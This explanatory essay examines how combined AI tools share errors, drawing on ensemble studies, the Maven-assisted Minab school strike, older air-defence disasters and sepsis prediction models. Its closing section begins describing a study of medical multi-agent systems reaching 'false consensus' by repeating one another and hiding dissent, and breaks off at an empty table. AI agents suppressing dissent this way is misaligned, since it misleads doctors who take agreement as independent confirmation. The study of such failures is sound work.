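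Majority voting helps a user who doesn't know which model is best. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. But 15 models with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would have reached at least 98% by voting, so shared errors prevented most of the possible gain.

The researchers also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group collectively "knows" the answer. This figure shows very little, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

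Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the questions. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had an error in its answer options. A hospital's tools could similarly all fail together because a page is missing from the patient's file.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested fast systems that choose an agent's next step by scoring a list of options, without writing out any reasoning. The tests covered 19,663 situations, most of them from simulated households and other text-based worlds. In 141 situations, all 14 of the reasonably accurate systems answered every factual question about the situation correctly and then chose the wrong action. If each system's errors of this kind had fallen at random among comparable situations, all 14 would never have made one in the same situation.

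Six of the 14 systems were the model Qwen3.8-27B or adaptations of it, and at least five others came from the Qwen or Gemma families, so the 14 were less varied than they might appear. Some answers were also wrongly marked as errors. When the researchers checked actions in the simulators by working out all the consequences, between 5% and 42% of the choices marked wrong were as good as the official answer, depending on the system and the simulator. If the answer key is wrong, good systems will seem to share a mistake. It is still hard to attribute the whole result to these problems, because GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, was right on 88% of all situations but on only 40% of those 141.

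### When the evidence is the same

Tools in a decision picture often work from the same records, which can make even quite different models fail together. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models from different companies on 1,189 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All three models received the same search results and had to determine whether each event had happened.

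The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, compared with about 0.47 for the five tools with the blurred X-rays. Kota calculates that a vote of three such models would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been unrelated. The actual vote was right 82.9% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 82.4%.

One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten articles in the search results mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Other shared errors did not come from missing evidence. A question about a budget law depended on whether it would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources pointed to cuts of about $825 billion, but all the models answered no because no article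 confirmed that the law had passed.

Kota found that agreement between models was, on its own, a poor guide to whether an answer was right. In one version of the system, all three models gave the same first answer to 1,002 questions, and about 80% of those answers were right, no better than a single model's usual accuracy. In another version, answers that were both unanimous and highly confident were right 98% of the time, but only 47% of the questions got such answers. Confidence may therefore be a better guide than the number of models that agree, at least for questions like these.

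### Where shared errors come from

Tools can have more in common than a model or a document:

| What the tools share | Example in the emergency department | What may help | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input | Several tools use an X-ray filed under the wrong name | A second measurement with its own origin | Both measurements may carry the wrong name |
| A base model | The image reader and the summariser adapt one foundation model | Different base models | Accurate models from different companies still make similar errors |
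| Training data | Both tools learned from hospitals with few patients over 90 | Records from other hospitals | Most hospitals may have few such patients |
| Labels | Both learned from the same radiologists' reports | Labels based on what later happened to the patient | Nobody may have followed up patients who seemed well |
| A hard case or vague definition | Doctors disagree about what counts as a "serious" infection | A clearer definition, or a doctor's review of borderline cases | Some cases are hard for everyone |

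Shared labels are the easiest cause of shared mistakes to overlook. Suppose radiologists often miss infections hidden behind the heart, and two image-reading tools learn from their reports. Both tools will miss the same infections. If the hospital also tests the tools against radiologists' reports, both will pass, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

In the experiments, systems from different universities or companies, or in different programming languages, still shared many errors. Knight and Leveson suggested copying hardware engineers, who look for ways that several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. For AI tools, this could mean changing the method as well as the supplier, for example by pairing a fast system with one that reasons first. GPT-6.1 scored 40% on the situations that all 14 fast systems failed on, which shows that this can help,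 though many shared errors may remain.

A hospital should also judge a second tool by what it adds to the first. Suppose the image reader is wrong about 100 patients in 1,000. Candidate A is wrong about 80 patients, 60 of whom are among those 100. Candidate B is wrong about 150, but only 20 are among the 100. A is more accurate by itself, but B is right about 80 of the patients the image reader gets wrong, while A is right about only 40. However, B also wrongly contradicts the image reader about 130 patients, compared with 20 for A, and somebody has to sort out those disagreements.

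### Sensors of different kinds

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models answering test questions, or from programs written to a single specification. It may not apply to sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar. The correlation between such sources could be far below the 0.5 or more that Kota found. For example, a patient who moves during an X-ray does not spoil a blood test. In bed 12, the blood result was the only evidence that did not come from the X-ray, and it conflicted with the rest.

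Different sensors can still share a cause of error. A good metal decoy may fool both a camera and a radar. Sensor data also passes through software, and a fault there can affect every display. In 1979, test data in an American warning system made several command centres' screens show the same non-existent Soviet attack. A language model that summarises the camera and radar results brings back the kind of shared error that separate sensors were supposed to avoid.

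### Counting joint errors in a working system

A hospital could find out whether its own tools make the same mistakes by counting how often they are wrong about the same patients. It would need to store each tool's output before the system combines the outputs. It would then take a random sample of patients, including some whom every tool had classified as healthy, and find out what, if anything, was wrong with them. It would have to base those diagnoses on evidence the tools had neither used nor been trained on, such as a later laboratory culture or the patient's condition after a month.

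If two tools are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the probability that both are wrong about the same patient is

> *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each tool is wrong for 10% of patients, their errors would coincide for about 10 patients in 1,000 if unrelated, and about 55 if the correlation were 0.5. A sample of 1,000 patients could easily distinguish the two cases. The hospital should also count missed infections and false alarms separately, because they cause different harm, but this would require a larger sample.

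Some of the overlap would come from patients who are difficult for any tool. Knight and Leveson argued that for the user it doesn't matter why programs fail together, only that they do. That is true for deciding how far to trust a vote, but to reduce the overlap, the hospital would also have to know its cause. One simple test is to change a single record on a copy of the system. If altering the image reader's result for bed 12 also changes the laboratory score and the summary, the three outputs are not independent evidence.

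Counting works only for errors that are fairly common. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, independent failures would coincide once in ten billion, and no hospital or air-defence unit will ever see that many cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the level of reliability that life-critical systems require, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Engineers can still install a second program as a safeguard, but they have no sound basis for multiplying the two failure rates to get the risk that both fail.

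## Military targeting and air defence

Armed forces were combining sensors into shared pictures decades before hospitals were, and official inquiries have closely examined several of the resulting disasters. The most recent case is a missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of a US-Israeli campaign that relied heavily on the AI platform Maven Smart System. It is also the hardest case to judge, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

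### How Maven gets from raw data to ranked options

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to put AI to military use. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industrial partner. CSIS estimates that about 80,000 people now use the resulting platform, which works roughly like this:

> satellite, drone, radar and text feeds → object detection → analyst's check → shared map → language models → ranked strike options → commander's order → damage review

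Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, reported that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. Before Maven, many of these sources used formats that other systems could not read, and analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

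Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts can confirm or correct the label. The map also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Language models answer questions in ordinary language, summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections. When a user selects a target, another program ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and the time they need. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

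Reports disagree about whether Maven also proposes what to hit. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use Maven to generate lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The reports may differ partly because "generating" a target can mean either finding an unknown missile launcher in a video or selecting a building that has been in a database for twenty years. Detection errors would matter most in the first case and outdated records in the second.

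### What the published figures measure

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded from them that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known figure for Maven's efficiency, and CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of productivity. But it compares an exercise with a war, and it doesn't include the rate of mistaken targets for either.

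CSIS also reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. O'Connor gives the same number for the joint US-Israeli attack, and 13,000 targets after a month. A thousand strikes a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone studied each target, because staff had prepared many of them years earlier. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

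Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. If 60% is the share of labels that are right, 400 of every 1,000 labels are wrong, and analysts who catch nine in ten of those errors still miss 40. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

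Even a perfect object detector might not have saved the school, because the records placed the building correctly and the error was about its use.

### The school in Minab

Satellite images from 2013 show the Minab school building inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Images from 2016 show that a fence separated the school from the base and that the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A playground and sports markings were also visible years before the attack.

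The 28th of February was a school day. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes how teachers called parents to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. The missiles reached Minab around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and hit at least five buildings in the compound. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media reported a toll of 182.

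The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base that day, and fragments at the scene consistent with the same weapon. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. President Trump has nevertheless questioned whether the United States was responsible.

There is much less public evidence about why the missiles hit a school, and most accounts come from anonymous officials. These accounts agree on the main points. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, the tool was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building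 several times, but nobody corrected the entry, which still described a naval facility. An official told the Associated Press that the people who prepared the targets did not know about the school.

Planners reportedly used images that were seven years old. Images from 2019 would already have shown the fence, so their age cannot be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked closely, or nobody compared them with older ones. According to *The New York Times*, the neglect arose partly because Iran's navy had never been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database.

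In July, CNN cited three unnamed sources who said the targeting software had shown senior officers alerts that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they wanted targets quickly at the start of the war. In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's inquiry, citing officials familiar with it. According to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary of that report in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the inquiry identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. It remains unclear which of Maven's tools, if any, handled the record for the school.

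At least six checks might have stopped the strike. Albergotti (2026) describes two of them, comparing images and searching public information, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

| Check | What it might have revealed | What reportedly happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the analyst's tool and the target database | The 2019 note | The link did not exist | *Los Angeles Times*, via The Decoder |
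| Age warnings in the targeting software | The record needed a new review | Commanders bypassed them | Unnamed CNN sources |
| No-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites | The building was a school | The list was out of date, and work on updating it had stopped | Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official |
| Computer comparison of old and new satellite images | The fence and new entrance | Unclear whether anyone asked for it | Military experts, via Albergotti |
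| Search of public information | An entry for the school in Iranian business listings | Analysts missed the information or did not add it to the database | Albergotti, citing Reuters for the listing |
| Target vetting, an optional review of the underlying intelligence | Any weakness in the evidence | Unclear whether Central Command did it | *Los Angeles Times*, via The Decoder |

These checks could also fail together, because a rush to begin the war could make officers skip the vetting and the image comparison and ignore the age warnings.

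### Would more connection have helped?

Albergotti's sources blame the people who maintain target lists. They say that planners had chosen the compound in advance from a list the United States had built up over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find moving or unknown targets. They think AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a program can compare two satellite photographs in detail or search the web. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also blames the Pentagon's procedures. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Unlike Albergotti's sources, Crootof thinks AI can magnify old errors and give people too much confidence in the results.

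This reading explains where the error came from. A similar error occurred in May 1999, long before Maven, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that planners looking for a Yugoslav arms agency had located the wrong building. The databases they checked it against still showed the embassy at its old address. But poor database upkeep does not explain why commanders in 2026 acted on a record that reportedly carried a warning. Albergotti's article appeared in March, before CNN and Bloomberg published their reports.

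Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, think it is too narrow to ask whether an AI model mistook a school for a base. In their view, AI-enabled planning quickly turned an old error into an attack and left people less opportunity to notice the mistake. They value "friction", the delays that give people time to doubt and verify. They also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that records went years without review, although the rules required one every three to five years.

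Speed shortens each review and also brings mistakes closer together. Suppose one record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A force that strikes ten targets a day will hit such a building about once in a hundred days, which leaves time to investigate before it happens again. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about one a day. Woodcock and Dorsey's argument is weaker because commanders can rush without AI. Officers reportedly bypassed warnings, which is good evidence of haste but does not show that Maven caused it. The school's entry had also been wrong for about a decade, so there had been plenty of time to correct it before the rush began.

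Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson and want more systems linked. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. If they had been, the 2019 note might have appeared beside the building's entry. The experts also suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. An enemy could abuse this check by labelling a barracks as a school, which is one reason to leave the decision to a person.

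The reported age warnings make this remedy look less certain, because officers were already bypassing the system's messages and a new link would have added one more. A specific message might have worked better. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry a warning that the record is old, and five carry an analyst's note that the site may be civilian. A commander who wants to attack tomorrow cannot have all 600 reviewed, but could easily hold back the five. Designers therefore have to decide which facts the link passes on and which of them can stop a strike.

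Palantir denies that there is evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). MyJoyOnline reports that the head of Palantir's British business has argued that armed forces decide how to use the company's targeting tools. By November the company was stressing the protection of civilians, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) presents as a new approach to Washington. Palantir's denial may well be correct, but in Leveson's account of accidents, a system can cause harm even when every component meets its specification. If Maven displayed exactly what the database contained, the picture was wrong even though the software worked.

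The strike is therefore evidence against both joining tools and leaving them separate. The target database was connected to strike planning, so its error could lead to a missile strike, and the correction did not reach the planners because it was held in a tool that was not connected. In the invented emergency department, the time of the X-ray was lost before the doctor saw the list for bed 12. In Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the people in charge were told how old the evidence was and proceeded anyway.

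### An airliner with two numbers

Two older cases have had full official inquiries. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off only seven minutes earlier. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that combines radar and other signals into one picture of nearby ships and aircraft.

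Crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had measured the aircraft correctly. The aircraft was climbing past 12,000 feet and sending the kind of identification code airliners use. The inquiry thought an operator had probably left the identification equipment aimed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft's code. The large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

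The ships' data link added another source of confusion. Each aircraft on the shared display had a track number. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474, while a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, gave it 4131. The computers matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131. The system later reassigned 4474 to a descending American jet more than 100 miles away. Analysts later pointed out that anyone who asked about 4474 at that moment would have received the jet's altitude and speed, which would match what the crew reported.

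If that happened, the fusion software correctly matched two tracks to one aircraft. The danger arose because the number was corrected on the display while people still had the old one in mind. A simple rule, such as not reusing a number within the same hour, would have prevented this particular mistake.

Crootof gives a different account, in which Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's symbol and automation bias was a primary cause of the shootdown. The inquiry's findings only partly support this, because the ship's computers had the correct altitude but the crew trusted spoken reports that contradicted it. Fogarty blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The captain of the *Sides*, who had the same aircraft on display, judged it no threat.

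### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

Missing connections contributed to deaths in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting the plane.

A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software classified the returning aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, because the aircraft's descent matched its very broad criteria for one. The Tornado's identification system was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had no direct access to the wider picture of friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what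 they believed was self-defence. Any one of these problems might have been harmless by itself, like the failures in Perrow's account of Three Mile Island.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It reported that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that air-defence systems were far from routinely sharing their data and matching one another's tracks, though many people assumed they did. The data links meant to let a battery recognise friendly aircraft had performed poorly.

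According to the same summary, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, giving the batteries millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were three million such opportunities, three dangerous errors would be a rate of one in a million. Most engineers would be very pleased with that rate in a test, and no peacetime exercise is large enough to measure it. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time, so switching them off would also have led to deaths.

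### The attack that the sensors had not seen

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 ended better. Screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, and at three other command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected anything, and concluded within minutes that the attack was not real. A 1981 report by the US General Accounting Office explained that test data had got into the live warning system.

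The four command centres were all repeating one source, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The officers could discover this because they could still reach the original sensors without going through the faulty software. Checking the raw altitude would have helped the crew of the *Vincennes* in the same way, but they had little time and no display that made the trend obvious.

American missile warning also follows a rule that engineers call dual phenomenology. Officers want to see a warning from two kinds of sensor, which work on different physical principles, before they treat it as confirmed. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars use radio waves to detect the missile itself some minutes later. In 1960 the rising moon caused an American radar in Greenland to report a missile attack, and in 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds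 caused Soviet satellites to report launches that had not happened. Neither the moon nor the sunlit clouds would have caused a false warning on the other kind of sensor.

Suppose two kinds of sensor each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will raise one on the same day only once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. Now suppose that both send their data through one program, which wrongly shows both detecting an attack on one day in 10,000. A false "confirmed" attack will then appear on the screens about every 27 years. Requiring two sources to agree therefore works only if they stay separate until they reach the person who compares them.

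Requiring two sensors to agree also has drawbacks. If each sensor detects 98% of real attacks, and their misses are unrelated, both detect only about 96%. Waiting for the second sensor also takes time. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves time for a second check, but the Patriot crew had a minute. The planners of the Minab strike had much more time to check than either would allow, because their target was a building and could not move.

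Two kinds of sensor would still not be enough to establish how a building is used. A camera and a radar would both have confirmed a large structure at the listed coordinates, but not whether the people inside were sailors or children. A useful second source would be evidence of the building's use that does not come from the target database, such as a public listing or recent images of people coming and going.

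### The missing comparison

These cases all came to light because something went badly wrong or nearly did. They show how errors spread through combined pictures, but they cannot show whether such pictures cause more mistaken strikes than older methods. Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. That figure does not measure what proportion of all strikes hit the wrong target.

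A fair comparison would need error rates for similar strikes planned with and without Maven. The strikes would have to match in the type of target, the density of the surrounding population and the time available, since a fixed radar station in a desert is easier to identify than a moving car in a city. Even then, the error rate can fall while the number of mistakes rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that older methods produce 1,000 strikes, two of them on mistaken targets, while Maven makes 13,000 strikes possible, 13 of them on mistaken targets. Maven then has half the error rate but more than six times as many mistakes. Which figure matters more depends on whether the additional strikes were worth making.

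The Pentagon would also have to look for its mistakes. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a full damage assessment has three stages. The first two ended within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third, in which analysts normally review all the relevant images and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. An official responded that an independent investigation had replaced it and that Central Command had received the results in April. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Tim Kaine asked Hegseth what procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows.

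Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. One way to check would be to have analysts who took no part in the planning review a random sample of past strikes, including those that drew no complaints, and establish what each building was on the day of the attack.

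## Clinical decision pipelines

Hospitals usually find out much sooner than armed forces whether a warning was right. A laboratory culture grows bacteria or it doesn't, and most patients recover or get worse within days. This should make combined tools easier to test in medicine than in war. But a warning also changes the patient's treatment, so the outcome doesn't show what would have happened without the warning.

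### From the patient record to an alert

One well-documented chain predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic patient records, supplies the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 health-care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using its current version in August 2025. It works roughly like this:

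> vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments, diagnoses, drugs given → sepsis score from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes → alert above the hospital's threshold → doctor's orders → patient record → next score

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the model's inputs, several of which record what staff already think. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed them could raise the score, which then seemed to confirm the suspicion. The junior doctor's note about bed 12 had the same effect.

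Other AI tools can write to the same patient record. Suppose a program drafts a visit note from a recording and turns "no fever since Monday" into "fever since Monday". A tool that summarises the record will repeat the mistake. If a clerk assigns a diagnosis code based on the note, the mistake will also affect a risk score that uses codes but not text.

Stanford Medicine discusses about 4,000 cancer patients a year in tumour boards, meetings where specialists plan treatment together. According to Microsoft, Stanford's doctors already use summaries of this kind, written by a foundation model, in these meetings, and Stanford is exploring a coordinator that would also search treatment guidelines and clinical trials. The surgeon and the radiologist at such a meeting have different training, but if both rely on a summary that leaves out an old scan, neither may think to mention it.

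### One weak score among many alerts

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that an outside evaluation at a large academic hospital in 2021 found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. The model's AUROC in that evaluation was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other evaluations.

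Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A sepsis score with the 2021 results would flag 180 patients, about 23 of them correctly, and miss the other 47 who have sepsis. Suppose the hospital's other tools raise 100 alerts about these patients, of which 40 are correct. Adding the sepsis score brings the total to 280 alerts, of which 63 are correct, so the share of correct alerts falls from 40% to about 23%. If the staff have time to check only 100 alerts and cannot tell which are correct, they will find about 23 real problems instead of 40, even though the other tools work as well as before. A display that shows which tool raised each alert would let them check alerts from the more accurate tools first, but a single combined score would not.

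Epic has since replaced the fixed formula with a model that it can train on each hospital's own patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Regression with fixed weights | Many decision trees, trained locally |
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |
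| Organisations using it in August 2025 | More than 100 | 95 |

The new version was better at every site, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeated alerts about the same patient for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

The scores are also hard to combine with other evidence. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a fusion program that treated a score of 30 as equally worrying everywhere would be wrong. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis had met the criteria by the end of that hour without having a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. A ranker that treated their missing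 scores as low would put some very ill people near the bottom of the list.

### Who drops off the list

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines what happens when a model gains laboratory results that only some patients have. One experiment listed the 20% of visits that the model scored highest. After the model gained laboratory data, the list included more of the patients with results who were later admitted to hospital. Among admitted patients without results, the share listed fell by 72% to 80% in each of the five racial groups. For patients without results who were covered by Medicaid and later admitted, the share fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

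Places on the list were limited, so patients with laboratory results displaced those without them. The researchers also tried freezing the original model and adding a separate term for laboratory results. Patients without results then kept their order relative to one another, but the others still moved past them, and the list caught only 7.3% of those who were admitted. The gap closed only when the system filled the list differently. A hospital could, for example, reserve some places for patients who have not yet had blood tests.

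### When a correct warning spoils the data

When doctors act on a model's warnings, they change the patient records, which can make the next model trained on them worse. Suppose 100 patients have a certain abnormal blood result, and 40 of them would die with ordinary care, compared with 5% of other patients. A model flags the 100, doctors treat them early, and only five die. A new model trained on these records will predict the same risk for patients with and without the abnormal result. If the hospital switches to the new model, the warnings stop, and deaths among these patients may rise again.

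Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in 2023 with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They used models that predict death and acute kidney injury within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the losses, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains the mechanisms:

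| Situation | How the data change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital retrains its mortality model after using it | Prevented deaths make the warning signs look harmless | 9–39% of specificity after one retraining |
| The hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a new mortality model | Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths | 8–15% of specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Acting on one prediction makes the other out of date | 1–28% of each model's effective accuracy |

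Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. A mortality model with 80% specificity wrongly flags 200 of every 1,000 survivors. If its specificity falls by 9% to 39% of that starting value, it wrongly flags between 272 and 512.

The problem arises even without retraining when a hospital uses both models at once. If the kidney model's warning leads a doctor to give fluids, a mortality score based on earlier measurements no longer describes the patient. The hospital would have to take new measurements to update the score, which can be expensive or impractical.

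These were simulations, and the losses in a real hospital depend on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works. A score spoils the data only if doctors act on it, so the problem is worst for good tools, and testing each tool before installation would not reveal it.

### What happens in live use

Evidence from working hospitals is thinner and more mixed. After a model goes into use, its measured accuracy can be wrong in either direction:

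| Prediction | What staff do | What the record then shows | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient will return to hospital | Arrange a follow-up visit that prevents it | No return | Too low |
| The patient has sepsis | Order a culture and antibiotics | A suspected infection | Too high |
| The patient will die | Give less treatment | A death | Too high |

The readmission example comes from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026). Wong and colleagues acknowledge the sepsis problem in their own study. They counted an infection as suspected if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels when the hospitals adopted the new model, which suggests that the effect was small. However, these hospitals were already using alerts from the old model, so the comparison does not show the effect of introducing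 alerts for the first time. *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*, published by pharmaphorum, describes cases like the last example as "harmful self-fulfilling prophecies", in which a prediction can look accurate because it caused the harm.

The retraining problem arises in practice in Scotland, where general practitioners can already see SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out that doctors may act on the old version's scores, which complicates introducing a new version.

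Clinical prediction models need retraining because patients and treatments change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a model retrained every week with one left unchanged. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual admission rates was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without it. The comparison was a simulation on past data, so it is only weak evidence of what happens once staff act on the predictions.

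One remedy is to keep some data free of the model's influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that developers need recent data on care given without the model's score, which they can get by withholding the score from a group of patients. These patients may miss a useful warning. If a score prevents one death per 500 patients, withholding it from 5,000 would lead to about ten more deaths. But retraining the model on data its score has influenced could eventually lead to more deaths than that.

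*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a method that does not require withholding alerts at random. If a system sends an alert at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 have almost the same risk but may get different care. The difference in their outcomes shows the alert's effect, even if the hospital updates the model during the study. The method reveals little about the effect on patients far from the threshold, such as those who score 20 or 95.

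### Agreement among medical agents

Some newer systems replace part of the chain with several language-model agents that discuss a case like a team of doctors. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines how such agents reach agreement. Their term "false consensus" means agreement that arises because agents repeat one another, lose track of the evidence or hide dissent, but that a doctor might mistake for independent confirmation.

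The study tested six systems with different procedures. For example, doctor agents in ColaCare review a draft conclusion. Agents in ReConcile exchange answers and then vote, with more weight given to confident answers. MDAgents gives easy cases to one agent and hard ones to a team. Each system answered 600 multiple-choice questions, half of them about medical images, with each of four language models, for a total of 14,400 cases.

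A language model first described errors in 720 discussion records, and two clinical experts sorted these into ten types of failure. Two experts then checked 360 further records and found no new types. Finally, an automated auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, looked for the ten types at set points in each of the 14,400 cases.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
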